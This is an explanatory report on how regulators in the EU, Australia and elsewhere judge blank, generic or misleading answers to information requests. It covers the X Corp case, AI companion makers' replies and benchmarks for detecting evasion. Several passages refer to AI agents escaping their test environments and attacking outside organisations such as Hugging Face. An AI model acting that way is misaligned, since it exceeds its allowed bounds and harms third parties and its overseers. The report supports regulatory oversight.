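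None of this establishes that developers evaded the Commission's questions. According to public descriptions, the Commission asked in August how developers test, protect and monitor their models, so leaving out information it hadn't requested wasn't evasion. It could arguably have asked for a count then, since the attack on Hugging Face had happened more than a month earlier. Virkkunen's remark about the press also covered incidents at other companies, and a developer may not have reported an escape because it hadn't noticed it.

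### Does the AI Act cover an escape during testing?

The question about effects in the EU also helps establish whether the AI Act applies to the incidents. The Act exempts research, development and testing before a model goes on the market, and the known escapes happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers these cases at all. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the Act clearly doesn't cover development and testing, and called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as having been put into service.

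An unnamed Commission official partly agreed with him. The official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. On this view, the Act is enforceable in the Hugging Face incident, which Bot Mutiny notes affected customers in the EU.

If the official is right, a developer's answer to "was the EU affected?" helps decide whether the Commission may pursue the matter. A developer would therefore gain more from a vague reply here, such as "we have no indication of significant effects in the Union", than anywhere else in the questionnaire. The Commission could also find out from the organisations that the agents attacked, which know where their servers and customers are.

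Bloomberg's sources suggest another route, under which the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This theory depends more on what the developer did beforehand than on where the damage fell. Scannell's objection applies to it too, perhaps with more force. Neither company appears to have used the exemption as a reason not to reply. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg in early December that the Commission was assessing replies from both.

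The same article reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against the two companies in December or January. The spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information. The procedural rules for such cases, which also cover a company's access to the file, have been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Bloomberg's sources suggest the case would be about the escapes and the companies' handling of risk, and they don't mention the quality of the answers.

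### The Bing request of 2024

The Commission has told an AI developer that its answer was incomplete, but it did so under the Digital Services Act. On 14 March 2024 it sent requests about the risks of generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) to eight large platforms and search engines. One was Microsoft's Bing, a search engine with a built-in chatbot and image generator. The Commission asked about false answers, the spread of deepfakes and the manipulation of services in ways that could mislead voters, with European Parliament elections due that June.

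Microsoft's reply did not include internal documents and data that the Commission wanted. On 17 May the Commission turned the request into a binding decision and gave Microsoft until 27 May to provide them. Missing the deadline could have led to a fine of up to 1% of the company's annual income or worldwide turnover, plus daily penalties.

In 2024 the Commission pointed to information it had already asked for and not received, but in November 2026, as far as outsiders can tell, it asked for something new. The Digital Services Act also let officials follow a simple request with a binding decision. Article 91 has no such second step, so if OpenAI or Anthropic leaves something out, the Commission can ask again more precisely, test the model itself or open proceedings.

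A year after the deadline, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings over Bing or fined Microsoft, and it had not said publicly whether the second reply contained everything it had asked for.

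## What did Australia's regulator do with blank, generic and partial answers?

Australia has the fullest public record of a regulator grading answers. In 2023 the regulator, eSafety, formally warned Google for giving generic answers and tried to fine X Corp, the owner of X (formerly Twitter), for blank and partial ones. X Corp refused to pay, and a court ordered a penalty only in May 2026, after the company had admitted the breach. Makers of AI companions later gave eSafety some answers that contained about as little information, but eSafety did not call any of them inadequate when it published its findings.

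### The notices of February 2023

On 22 February 2023 eSafety sent notices to Google, Twitter, TikTok, Twitch and Discord about the sexual exploitation of children on their services. Each company got its own questions, a template and 35 days to answer. According to eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2023), officials first checked whether the company had answered every question. If a box was blank, or a reply skipped part of a question, they wrote back, gave the company another chance to answer and asked why the information was missing. They also queried answers they couldn't understand. They did not check whether the answers were true.

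eSafety judged whether a company's answer was complete separately from whether the company behaved well. Discord told eSafety that it did not look for child abuse in livestreams because that would be "prohibitively expensive". *Second set of tech giants falling short in tackling child sexual exploitation*, published by eSafety, lists this among the industry's failings, but eSafety had no complaint about Discord's reply. X left out what it did about livestreams, and eSafety tried to fine it for that omission, among other failures.

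### A warning for Google, a fine for X

Some of Google's answers were irrelevant or generic. In others, Google combined figures for several services when eSafety had asked about each one separately. Combined answers can hide the weakest service. For example, Google used technology to detect child grooming on YouTube but not on Gmail, Chat, Meet or Messages, and a statement about "our services" could easily have hidden the difference.

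Google said it could not provide some of the information in the time available. But it had not asked for more time during the notice period, and it supplied several of the missing facts after eSafety wrote back. eSafety's *Formal Warning to Google LLC* (2023) concludes that Google was capable of complying and had broken the law by "not adequately answering specific questions". The warning doesn't identify the questions or quote an answer, so it shows other companies that a generic answer may be unlawful, but not how generic it has to be.

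The problem continued after the warning. In 2025, eSafety's *Tech giants are still making minimal efforts to tackle the growing scourge*, which covered a later series of notices, reported that Google and Apple had not provided the number of their trust and safety staff.

X did not adequately answer 14 questions in its March 2023 reply. It left some entirely blank and gave incomplete or inaccurate answers to others. The questions included how long X took to respond to reports of child sexual exploitation, which tools it used to detect such material, and how many safety and policy staff remained after Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and cut jobs.

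X's second answer was better but still flawed. eSafety had asked for the names of the tools X used for hash matching, which compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. X added the name of one tool and mentioned internal machine-learning models that had no names. In a footnote to its published table, eSafety noted that the models were not hash-matching tools.

eSafety also used X's second reply as evidence against the first, reasoning in its *Service Provider Notification to X Corp* (2023) that X must have held much of the information all along because it could supply it a month later. A company that fully answers a deficiency letter (a regulator's list of the questions the company failed to answer) may therefore prove that it could have answered fully the first time. Staying silent would normally be worse, though, because the breach would continue.

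eSafety considered X's failure more serious than Google's and gave it an infringement notice for A$610,500. An infringement notice lets a company settle the matter by paying, and leaves the regulator free to go to court if it doesn't.

It isn't obvious that a blank answer deserves a heavier penalty than a generic one, which is harder to spot. If companies expected a fine for blank answers but only a warning for generic ones, they would write anything to avoid leaving a blank. The two cases don't fully support that expectation, because X had also given incomplete and inaccurate answers, and eSafety did not say how much of the fine was for the blanks.

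Julie Inman Grant, who heads eSafety, suggested that both companies left gaps either because they didn't want to answer, given how it would look, or because they needed better systems for examining their own operations. She found both possibilities worrying. She didn't have to establish which was true, because compliance with section 57 depends on what a company was capable of reporting, not on its motive.

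### X's answers on online hate

eSafety sent X another notice on 21 June 2023, this time about hateful posts and messages. X asked for more time twice and ended up with 57 days. Even so, eSafety's *Service Provider Notification to X Corp* (2024) again finds fault with 14 answers. eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices* calls them "incorrect, significantly incomplete or irrelevant".

Those words match accurate, complete and responsive, three of the four qualities of an answer. "Significantly" suggests eSafety will overlook a small gap. The list has no word for an answer that is true and on topic but useless, although eSafety had called Google's answers "generic" two months earlier.

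This time eSafety published a formal notice of non-compliance instead of fining X. It counted in X's favour that its October reply to eSafety's September follow-up questions had tried to fill the gaps. X seems to have cared about publication. According to an internal note released by eSafety (2024), the company asked in November 2023 for time to seek an injunction against the publication of the summary, the notice or both.

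eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024) summarises what X eventually supplied, and the best of it is very informative. The number of engineers working on trust and safety had fallen from 279 on the day before Musk's takeover to 55 at the end of May 2023. The median time X took to respond to a report of hate in a direct message had risen from 16 hours to 28.

Other answers in the same summary are much weaker:

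- eSafety asked whether X had taken advice from communities that hateful posts target. X said it kept no record, but had taken part in "conversations on this topic on a global stage".
- Asked how it had changed its policy on hateful conduct, and how data had informed the changes, X replied that it had labelled more than 700,000 posts and that labelled posts reached fewer people. It had reported these figures in July 2023, after the period covered by the notice, and they describe the effects of a policy rather than the reasons for changing it.
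- X said it had reinstated 6,103 accounts that it had previously banned. eSafety had to add that it "understands this to relate to accounts in Australia", so even a precise number had left it guessing about what X had counted.

eSafety doesn't say which of these, if any, were among the 14.

### eSafety Commissioner v X Corp

X did not pay the A$610,500. In November 2023 it asked the Federal Court to review the case, and in December eSafety began proceedings for a penalty. The court paused the penalty proceedings while it dealt with X's objections, which took until July 2025.

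X mainly disputed its duty to answer, rather than the quality of its answers. Twitter, Inc. received the notice in February 2023 and merged into X Corp on 15 March, two weeks before the deadline. According to eSafety, X argued that the duty had not survived the merger. The court rejected this argument in October 2024, and three Full Court judges agreed on appeal. eSafety's *Full Federal Court rejects X Corp. appeal* reports that X lost on every ground.

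X also argued that the infringement notice was invalid because eSafety had given it more time to respond. The Federal Court of Australia held that eSafety had not granted an extension. X was probably relying on the follow-up letter, which invited answers after the deadline had passed. If so, the ruling lets a regulator offer a second chance without excusing the first failure. If follow-up letters did extend the deadline, a cautious regulator might stop sending them.

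In a separate case, about a March 2024 notice on terrorist and violent extremist material, X disputed whether eSafety could ask questions. The law uses the word "report", which a company might prefer to write in its own way. According to eSafety, a tribunal decided that the regulator may ask questions as long as it frames them by reference to the government's safety expectations. Without that power, eSafety would find it much harder to show that an answer is missing, because a company writing a free-form report would have no specific questions to answer.

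By the penalty hearing on 21 May 2026, the two sides had agreed on the outcome. Wheelahan (2026), in *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)*, described the notice as a list of 31 questions. A question typically began with a part requiring a yes, a no or a number, followed by parts requiring an explanation. X admitted that it had left five items blank that it could have answered, and had answered another 25 less fully than it could have.

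These 30 items come from 14 of the 31 questions, the same number that eSafety had counted three years earlier. Nearly all of them are lettered parts of a question, such as 1(b) and 1(c). This suggests that X often gave the short answer but too little of the explanation a regulator needs to judge whether a "yes" is meaningful.

eSafety had sent its deficiency letter on 6 April 2023, eight days after the deadline, and X had sent a supplementary reply on 5 May. The parties agreed that the breach ended on that day, so it had lasted a little over five weeks. They proposed a penalty of A$650,000, against a maximum of A$687,500, and a contribution of A$100,000 to eSafety's costs in three related cases.

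Wheelahan approved both sums. He accepted some points in X's favour, including that the breach was short, that answering had taken work because of how X stored its data, and that this was the first notice of its kind Twitter had received. He still thought a penalty for a substantial corporation had to be near the maximum to deter. X owed A$39,500 more than the original fine, before costs.

### What the X case leaves undecided

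Because X admitted the breach, no court has decided a contested case about how full an answer must be. Wheelahan acknowledged in paragraph 18 that the question of whether X had complied could have led to "extensive argument" because of the capability test in section 57. Because the parties had agreed on orders, he only had to be satisfied that those orders were appropriate, which is an easier question than whether a disputed paragraph was detailed enough. A developer that insists its two sentences on safeguards were the best it could do would be raising a new issue.

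Regulators can learn even less from the case about false answers. When it sued, eSafety alleged that X had either not responded to certain questions or not responded "truthfully and accurately". The court's declaration covers only the items that X left unanswered or answered less fully than it could. But X had also given at least one wrong answer. After eSafety published its report in October 2023, X wrote that its information about detecting child abuse in livestreams was inaccurate "due to an inadvertent error". X sent this correction five months after the agreed end of the breach, so the error apparently did not prolong the breach.

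Outsiders can't study the inadequate answers either. At X's request, and without opposition from eSafety, Wheelahan made both of X's replies confidential because they describe how X detects abuse material and could help people avoid detection. That is a good reason, but it means a lawyer advising another company can see that X's answers to questions 7(a) to 7(f) fell short without seeing what X wrote.

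### What four makers of AI companions answered

Four AI companion makers received notices on 16 October 2025: Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi. eSafety warned that a company could face penalties of up to A$825,000 a day for failing to comply. (In the X case, the parties agreed on a single maximum penalty for the whole five weeks.) The findings came out in March 2026.

In one question, eSafety asked for the error rate of each tool meant to keep harmful material out of a model's training data, user prompts and outputs. It defined the error rate as the percentage of incorrect predictions. None of the four answers that eSafety summarises contains a percentage.

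| Company | Its answer on error rates | What the published answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chub AI | It did not have the figure for any of its tools | How it knows whether the tools work |
| Nomi | For some tools it had figures over a year ago but no longer recorded them; for others it did not know | What the last figures were, and why it stopped |
| Chai | "High", "medium" or "low", depending on the tool | How many errors count as "high" |
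| Character.AI | Its methods did not translate into an error rate; it used other measures | The results of those measures |

Chub AI's answer is the least flattering and arguably the most useful, because it shows that the company relied on tools without knowing how accurate they were. Nomi's answer exposes a weakness in the capability test, since a company that stops recording an embarrassing number may eventually have nothing to hand over. Nothing suggests that Nomi, which had seven staff in total, stopped for that reason.

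Chai admitted to the regulator that some of its safety tools had a high error rate, but different companies could use "high" to mean 5% or 40%.

Character.AI's measures included precision, the share of flagged messages that are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful messages that the tool flags. Suppose a filter checks 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. It flags 160, and 80 of those are harmful, so its precision is 50% and its recall is 80%. It has made 100 mistakes (80 false alarms and 20 misses), which is an error rate of 1%. A broken filter that flags nothing would also have an error rate of 1%, because it would miss all 100 harmful messages.

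Character.AI's answer had some merit, because precision and recall are more informative about a filter than the error rate eSafety requested. But a company calculates them by counting the filter's mistakes on a set of messages, and it could normally have worked out an error rate from the same counts. A better measure helps the regulator only if the company also supplies the result. eSafety published only summaries and withheld some details, so Character.AI may have supplied its results in confidence.

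eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations Regulatory Guidance* (2025) has a rule for this situation. A company that doesn't collect a figure and can't obtain it should offer other relevant data, but it must check with eSafety that the substitute is acceptable. Whether any of the four did so is not public. The guidance dates from December 2025, two months after the notices went out, so the companies may have worked from an earlier version.

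Character.AI was vaguer about safety frameworks, which are structured sets of rules and checks for developing AI. eSafety listed several and asked which ones the company used. Character.AI acknowledged that it did not explicitly address every aspect of them but said its operations did "align with the underlying principles". Almost any company could say this about almost any framework. Because eSafety had asked about specific frameworks, it could publish the phrase and still record that none of the four companies had reported using one on the list.

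eSafety handled staffing in much the same way. Nomi explained that it assigned nobody specifically to trust and safety but did spend staff time on it, and eSafety recorded a zero with the explanation in a note.

A confident answer can still need checking. Chub AI said that from July 2025 it had "completely blocked" adult-oriented companions for all users in Australia. But eSafety found that Australians who searched for some companions saw a message telling them that the law restricted the content in their country and advising them to use a VPN, a service that can make a user appear to be somewhere else. The company's claim might be literally true, but a reader who didn't know about the message would think Australian users were much better protected than they were.

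### Did eSafety call any of these replies non-compliant?

eSafety did not complain about how the companies had answered, either in its 2026 report or in the press release. It did strongly criticise failures in their safeguards, such as weak age checks and models that nobody had red-teamed. The 2023 report had a chapter on which companies had failed to comply with their notices and why, but the 2026 report does not.

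This doesn't mean eSafety approved of the answers. It may have accepted that small companies didn't have the figures, or agreed beforehand to accept substitutes. It may also have decided that its lawyers were more useful on other work. New industry codes that apply to AI chatbots came fully into effect on 9 March 2026. A company that disobeys a direction to comply with them faces a penalty of up to A$49.5 million, about 76 times what X had to pay over its answers.

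After receiving the notices, Character.AI introduced age checks for Australian users and removed open-ended chat for those under 18, and Chai stopped offering free chat in Australia. According to the report, Chub AI withdrew from Australia on 1 October 2025, two weeks before the notice. But according to the press release, the withdrawal resulted from the notice process, so eSafety may have contacted the company earlier. Chub AI still answered for July to September, when it was operating in Australia.

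As in 2023, eSafety did not test what the companies told it. It also made at least one mistake in reporting their answers. According to the report's text, Nomi used no tools to check for self-harm material in the output of 17% of its models. According to the description of the chart beside it, Nomi used tools on 17% and none on 83%. The figures for pornography conflict in the same way, with 33% unchecked in the text and 67% in the chart. Readers can't tell which figures Nomi gave.

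In late 2026 Inman Grant argued that company policies and assurances are not enough to show whether safeguards work, according to Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*. She wants regulators to have the technical skill and legal power to examine platforms and AI systems themselves.

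## What forms does an evasive answer take?

X's blanks and Google's generic statements are two of the ten forms in the table below. Each reply in the table responds to the same invented question: "From January to June, how many times did each of your models break out of its test environment, and what did you change after each escape?"

The invented developer sells one model, Alder, and uses another, Birch, only in-house. Alder escaped six times and Birch three times. Staff corrected a network setting after two of Alder's escapes and changed nothing after Alder's other four or Birch's three.

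| Form | What the developer does | Invented reply | Follow-up question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Leaves the box empty or writes something equivalent | "N/A" | "Did you have this information when you replied? If so, please send it. If not, why not?" |
| Generic answer | Makes a general statement where the question asks for specific facts | "We take containment very seriously and test our models in secure environments." | "How many escapes were there? Please give a number for each model, even if it is zero." |
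| Policy in place of practice | Describes its rules when the question is about what happened | "Our policy requires staff to log every escape and review it within 48 hours." | "How many escapes did staff log, and how many did they review within 48 hours?" |
| Half-answer | Answers one part of the question and skips another | "Nine: six by Alder and three by Birch." | "What did you change after each of the nine? If nothing, please say so." |
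| Silent narrowing | Answers for only some models, products or dates, without saying so | "Six. We corrected a network setting after two of them and changed nothing after the other four." | "Which models and dates does this cover? Do you have any models that it leaves out?" |
| Redefinition | Gives a key word a meaning that changes the answer | "None." (The developer counts an escape only if a model copies itself to an outside computer.) | "How many times did a model reach any system outside its test environment?" |
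| Literally true but misleading | Chooses true words that lead the reader to a false conclusion | "Nine: six by Alder and three by Birch. Staff reviewed the network settings after every one." | "After which escapes did the review lead to a change?" |
| Bulk delivery | Sends a mass of documents with no pointer to the answer | "Please see our test records, attached (312 files)." | "Which file and page give the number of escapes by each model?" |
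| Promise of future work | Describes plans when the question is about the past | "We are building a better system for tracking escapes and expect to launch it in the autumn." | "What do your existing records show for January to June?" |
| Blanket secrecy | Calls the whole answer confidential without saying which parts need protection | "We cannot share this for security and commercial reasons." | "Which parts are confidential, and why? Please send the rest." |

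Strictly speaking, the blank and the secrecy claim aren't evasive, because neither looks like an answer. But the University of York's *Theresa May–the evasive prime minister* calls open refusals "overt" evasion and unacknowledged evasion "covert". The table includes overt forms because they withhold the same facts and an official still has to respond to them. Some secrecy claims are justified, and any of the ten replies could be an honest mistake.

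Silent narrowing and redefinition are probably the hardest forms to notice. "Six", with an account of what changed after each escape, looks like an excellent answer to an official who has never heard of Birch. "None" looks the same as a truthful zero. The regulator can use the follow-up questions to make the developer state what it counted. If the developer then insists that "six" covers every model it has, it has made a false statement, which is easier to prove than slanted wording.

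Replies often mix these forms. A developer might open with its policy, give a figure for one model and attach 300 files. It makes sense for the regulator to ask about scope first, because every number in the reply depends on it.

### What politicians do with awkward questions

Much of the research on non-answers comes from political interviews. Peter Bull, a psychologist at the University of York, and Kate Mayer published a classification of politicians' non-replies in 1993, and Bull has kept adding to it. *Slippery politicians?* (Bull, 2003) put the number of forms at 35 or more, and *The analysis of political equivocation by British political leaders* (Bull, 2025) lists 43. Some of them, such as attacking the interviewer, are unlikely to appear in a company's response because its lawyers would remove them.

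According to Jessica Bott, Bull added the generic answer to his list late, after finding that Theresa May, then Britain's prime minister, evaded questions in a way the list didn't cover. Her answers seemed relevant but lacked the specific information the question asked for. Bott also gives a good example of a literally true answer. When an interviewer asked John Major whether rooming houses in Brixton and Downing Street were "not so far apart after all", he replied that they were about four miles apart as the crow flies.

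Bull and Strawson, in *Can't answer?*, studied 23 sessions of parliamentary questions to Theresa May and found that she replied to 11% of the opposition leader's questions. In 43% of her evasive responses she ignored the question, and in 26% she answered a modified version of it, according to the University of York. When a developer ignores a numbered question in a written response, the omission is easy to see. A modified question is harder to spot, so companies have more reason to evade that way.

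Bull explains evasion with a theory from the psychologist Janet Bavelas and her colleagues that people tend to evade when every possible answer would have bad consequences but they still have to say something. Before Britain's 2001 election, party leaders took questions from both professional interviewers and members of the public. Bull found that they answered 47% of the professionals' questions and 73% of the public's. He judged that 58% of the professionals' questions left the politician with only bad answers, compared with 19% of the public's. The two groups' questions may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that having only bad answers caused the evasion.

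A developer asked how many escapes it has had is in the same bind, because "nine" sounds careless and "none" may suggest that nobody was looking. Regulators still have to ask such questions, since the answers matter most when they are embarrassing, but they can expect evasion and read those answers first. The politicians' reply rates don't carry over to developers, because a politician who dodges a question in an interview doesn't risk a fine.

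### Can readers agree on what is evasive?

*SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition for software that recognises evasive answers in interviews with US presidents. The competition used three classes of answer, which Thomas and co-authors published in 2024. A clear reply states the requested information explicitly. In a clear non-reply, the speaker declines to answer, claims not to know or asks for clarification. An ambivalent reply is anything in between.

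*PolERo* (2026), which adapts the scheme to Romanian, briefly defines the five types of ambivalent answer:

- implicit answers convey the information without stating it
- general answers lack the specificity that the question asked for
- partial answers give only half of what the question asked for
- dodging ignores the question
- deflection shifts to a different point.

None of the types covers silent narrowing, in which the respondent answers a narrower question than the one asked without saying so. A labeller who read the answer "Six", with its account of the fixes, would probably call it a clear reply.

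The 2024 dataset has 3,445 pairs of questions and answers from 287 interviews. Three people labelled the same 317 pairs. Their overall agreement, measured by kappa (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.64 for the three classes and 0.48 for the nine detailed types. They could nearly always tell a clear reply from a clear non-reply (kappa 0.97), but often disagreed about whether an answer was general or implicit (kappa 0.43).

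Trained readers can disagree about whether an answer is generic. If an official calls an answer evasive, the company can dispute the label. It is much harder to dispute a statement of what is missing, such as "Your answer to question 4 does not give the number of escapes by each model."

The competition registered 124 teams, which tested their software on 237 new pairs. The main score, macro-F1, is an average across the categories that falls with both misses and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. The best system scored 0.89 on the three classes but 0.68 on the nine types, no better than a baseline the organisers supplied. The scoring was fairly generous, because a system's label counted as correct if it matched any labeller's choice.

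Scores depended heavily on how a team used its model. The winning system in SemEval-2026 Task 6 first identified the detailed type of evasion, then used that to determine the broad class. *KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, used off the shelf, scored 0.74 on the three broad classes and 0.50 on the detailed types. Another team raised the three-class score to 0.85 by having the same model recheck the labels it had assigned with less confidence. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so a regulator could probably get higher scores today.

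### Evasion on earnings calls

The questions financial analysts ask company executives about their results more closely resemble a regulator's. In *EvasionBench*, Ma, Lin and Yang (2026) classify executives' answers as direct, intermediate or fully evasive. They first tried five levels, but people disagreed too often about which one applied.

Language models labelled the dataset's 84,000 training examples, and people labelled its 1,000 test examples. A second person labelled 100 of the test examples and matched the original label on 89, for a kappa of 0.835. Ten of the 11 disagreements involved the intermediate level, which includes answers that hedge or address a related topic.

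A small model that Ma and colleagues trained for the task performed best, with a macro-F1 of 0.85. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 did almost as well. The small model scored 0.92 on fully evasive answers and 0.80 on intermediate ones.

In just over half of its mistakes, the small model marked a direct answer as intermediate, typically because the speaker had hedged. For example, when a speaker was asked whether something would still happen and replied "We do expect it to occur soon", the model marked the answer as intermediate. A regulator using such a model could wrongly flag a developer that writes "we found nine escapes, but our monitoring may have missed others", although the hedge makes the answer more honest.

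The model also tended to classify a detailed description as a direct answer when the analyst had asked for a number. If a developer described two network fixes at length but never said how many escapes there were, similar software might well classify the response as direct.

The software would probably flag a larger share of good answers by mistake in real use than on the test, measured as a share of all its flags, because there would be fewer evasive answers to find. A third of the test answers were fully evasive, whereas Ma and colleagues cite a 2021 finding that executives gave non-answers to about 11% of analysts' questions.

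### Facts that are missing from the text

Both benchmarks test whether the words of an answer address the question, but not whether the speaker left out something they knew.

Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lie to me*, tested whether evasive wording on earnings calls predicts that a company will file its accounts late within about two years. They had a language model answer 45 yes-or-no questions about exchanges on 1,039 calls, such as whether the manager gave a number or refused to answer. Predictions based on the model's answers scored 0.55, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The length of the call alone scored 0.71, and a model that processed the audio averaged 0.85.

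Late filing is a rough proxy for evasion, since a company can dodge questions and still file on time. The low score may therefore be a poor measure of how well the model recognised evasive wording. But it does suggest that wording is weak evidence of hidden problems, and a regulator reading a written reply can't also listen to the speaker's voice.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested omissions more directly. They took accurate notes of medical consultations and either removed a fact or added or altered one. Language models then scored the notes against a transcript. Across the eight set-ups tested, the models scored the flawed note lower than the accurate one 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when one had been removed, compared with 50% for guessing.

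Fox and colleagues suggest that asking a model "is anything missing?" gives it nothing to check, because an omission leaves no text to point at. Listing every fact in the transcript and looking for each one in the note helped. One version of this method caught 25% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the accurate ones. Another caught 37% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. The original set-ups ran without step-by-step reasoning to save time and money, so a regulator that allowed more of both might do better.

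*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness in the models of early 2025. The best model scored about 70% at identifying deleted lines, even with the original document beside the edited one. The models' scores rose by an average of 36% when a marker showed where each deletion was. Ofcom can achieve a similar effect by requiring a table with one row per model, because a missing fact leaves an empty cell.

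But no table has a row for a model that the regulator doesn't know about. In both experiments the software had the full original, whereas a regulator's software would have the reply "Six" but not the developer's logs. Even a more capable model couldn't detect the omission from that reply, because nothing in it reveals that Birch exists.

Checking each sentence for truth doesn't solve this either. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, acknowledges that a logically sound claim can still mislead because readers infer more than it supports. "Staff reviewed the network settings after every one" would pass a check against the developer's own records. *RCMN* (2026) reports a related problem with public messages. Models could often recover the intent behind a message but were much less reliable at identifying how it misled people when that depended on omitted information.

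### Using software to screen replies

Language models are good enough to sort replies for a human reader. They can flag blanks, skipped parts of a question, general statements, and descriptions of policy where the regulator asked about events. This could save a lot of time when a regulator has 30 replies to read and few specialists.

Officials may spend all the time they save on the flagged answers and miss evasive ones that would not be flagged, such as a "six" that narrows the question or a "none" that redefines its terms. They also need to compare some unflagged answers with other evidence, such as incident reports, earlier replies or information from companies that a model attacked. Software can help if someone first lists the known escapes and has it check whether the reply accounts for each one. This finds only omissions of escapes that the regulator already knows about, but one such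 omission is a good reason to doubt the rest of the reply.

Human readers also miss omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions, and about the same share of other errors.

Fox and colleagues write that regulators are increasingly asked to trust AI systems that evaluate medical notes. Ma and colleagues, who study company disclosures, list regulatory monitoring as a possible use of their work but warn against treating a model's output as the only evidence for legal or regulatory action. Thomas and colleagues give a similar warning about judging politicians. An official challenging an answer should therefore base the challenge on the fact the answer omits, and use the software's score only to decide what to read.

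Ma and colleagues are releasing their data and trained model, so a developer could also run a draft reply through the classifier and reword it until the classifier rated it as direct. The reworded reply might be more informative, or it might only contain more numbers that don't address the question.

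## What legal tests separate an adequate answer from an evasive one?

An official who finds a gap in a reply still has to show that the law required the developer to fill it. The EU can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information. Britain requires information to be "accurate in all material respects", and Australia requires a company to comply "to the extent that the person is capable of doing so". In US federal civil lawsuits, Rule 37(a)(4) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure treats an evasive or incomplete answer as a failure to answer.

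A reply fails all four tests if it leaves out something the regulator plainly asked for and the company had on file. The tests differ in how they treat missing records, honest mistakes and answers that are true but useless. No court has yet applied the EU's wording to an AI developer. The best available guide is a set of three fines the Commission imposed under EU merger law, which uses nearly the same wording.

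### One reply under four tests

In the "Six" reply, the invented developer answered fully for Alder, the model it sells, but left out three escapes by Birch, its in-house model, even though the regulator had asked about each model. Suppose the lawyer who wrote the reply asked only Alder's team, while Birch's team had a log of all three escapes.

The table omits the limits on what each authority may ask about. Rule 37 wouldn't apply to a regulator's questionnaire, but the developer would be subject to it if a customer or the Federal Trade Commission sued in federal court.

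| Test | How it would probably treat "Six" | The developer's best defence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Incomplete, because the question covered each model, and misleading, because it suggests there were six escapes in all. Not asking Birch's team looks negligent | A careful company could have made the same mistake |
| UK Online Safety Act | A breach twice over: the reply doesn't follow the notice, and it misses three escapes out of nine | Birch's escapes were too trivial to be "material" (this answers only the charge of inaccuracy) |
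| Australian Online Safety Act | A breach, because the company had the log and could have reported the figure | Nobody had recorded Birch's escapes |
| US Rule 37(a)(4) | Incomplete, so the court treats the missing part as unanswered | The question was irrelevant or too burdensome, which the developer should have said at the time |

The Australian defence fails on these facts because the log exists. Even without the log, the defence would be weak, because the developer would still have been capable of a fuller answer than "six". The developer could have reported that it had a second model and didn't count that model's escapes.

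Of the four tests, only the EU's requires a finding of fault. An American judge, for example, can order a company to give a better answer even if it made an honest mistake.

### Three companies that left something out

Companies planning a large merger need the European Commission's approval. The Commission can fine them up to 1% of their turnover if they intentionally or negligently give it "incorrect or misleading" information. Sigma-Aldrich was the third company fined for this under the current merger law, after Facebook (€110 million) and General Electric (€52 million), according to CPI, a competition law publication.

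When Facebook was buying the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014, it told the European Commission in its notification form that it would be unable to match the two services' user accounts reliably and automatically. It repeated this in September, when officials asked about matching. Two years later WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers with their Facebook identities. According to the Commission's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017), automatic matching was already technically possible in 2014, and Facebook staff knew it.

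Facebook had weakened its claim by then. The European Commission's *Final Report of the Hearing Officer* quotes a June 2016 paper in which Facebook described a form of matching as "not widely available in 2014", rather than impossible. Facebook later admitted that its information had been incorrect or misleading and that it had been negligent.

When General Electric (GE) was buying a maker of wind turbine blades, the notification form required information about products likely to reach the market in the short or medium term. In January 2017 GE replied that it had no offshore turbine in development with a higher output than its existing 6-megawatt model. The European Commission's *Case M.8436* (2019) quotes letters that GE had sent to customers about three weeks before that reply, offering them a new turbine. In one letter, GE gave the end of March 2017 as the turbine's commercial release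 date.

GE's form was detailed. It covered competitors' plans for larger turbines as far ahead as 2025 and explained why GE wasn't developing an 8-megawatt turbine, but it didn't disclose that GE was offering customers a 12-megawatt one. The Commission found out about that offer because a customer wrote to it unprompted. In an earlier reply, GE had stressed five times that an internal proposal for a new turbine had been rejected, but its documents showed that work had continued on the same schedule.

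Sigma-Aldrich, a supplier of laboratory chemicals, answered with more care. Merck, a German drugs and chemicals company, was buying it, and to win approval the two companies offered to sell much of Sigma-Aldrich's European business in solvents and inorganics. The Commission wanted to know what belonged to that business. The European Commission's *Case M.8181 Merck / Sigma-Aldrich (Art. 14(1) proc.)* (2021) sets out the questions and answers:

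| What the Commission asked | What the companies replied | What the reply left out |
|---|---|---|
| Did Sigma-Aldrich have "any R&D agreements with third parties related to solvents and inorganics"? | No "formal" agreements for its "current" products | A 2011 agreement with the instrument maker Metrohm to develop iCap, a packaging project for these chemicals |
| Which staff were responsible for research on these chemicals, and where did they work? | No "dedicated" research staff, apart from limited quality testing | Employees working on iCap, nearly all of them at one Swiss site |
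| What were "all differences" between the business for sale and the existing one? | A list of excluded items | iCap, which Sigma-Aldrich meant to keep |

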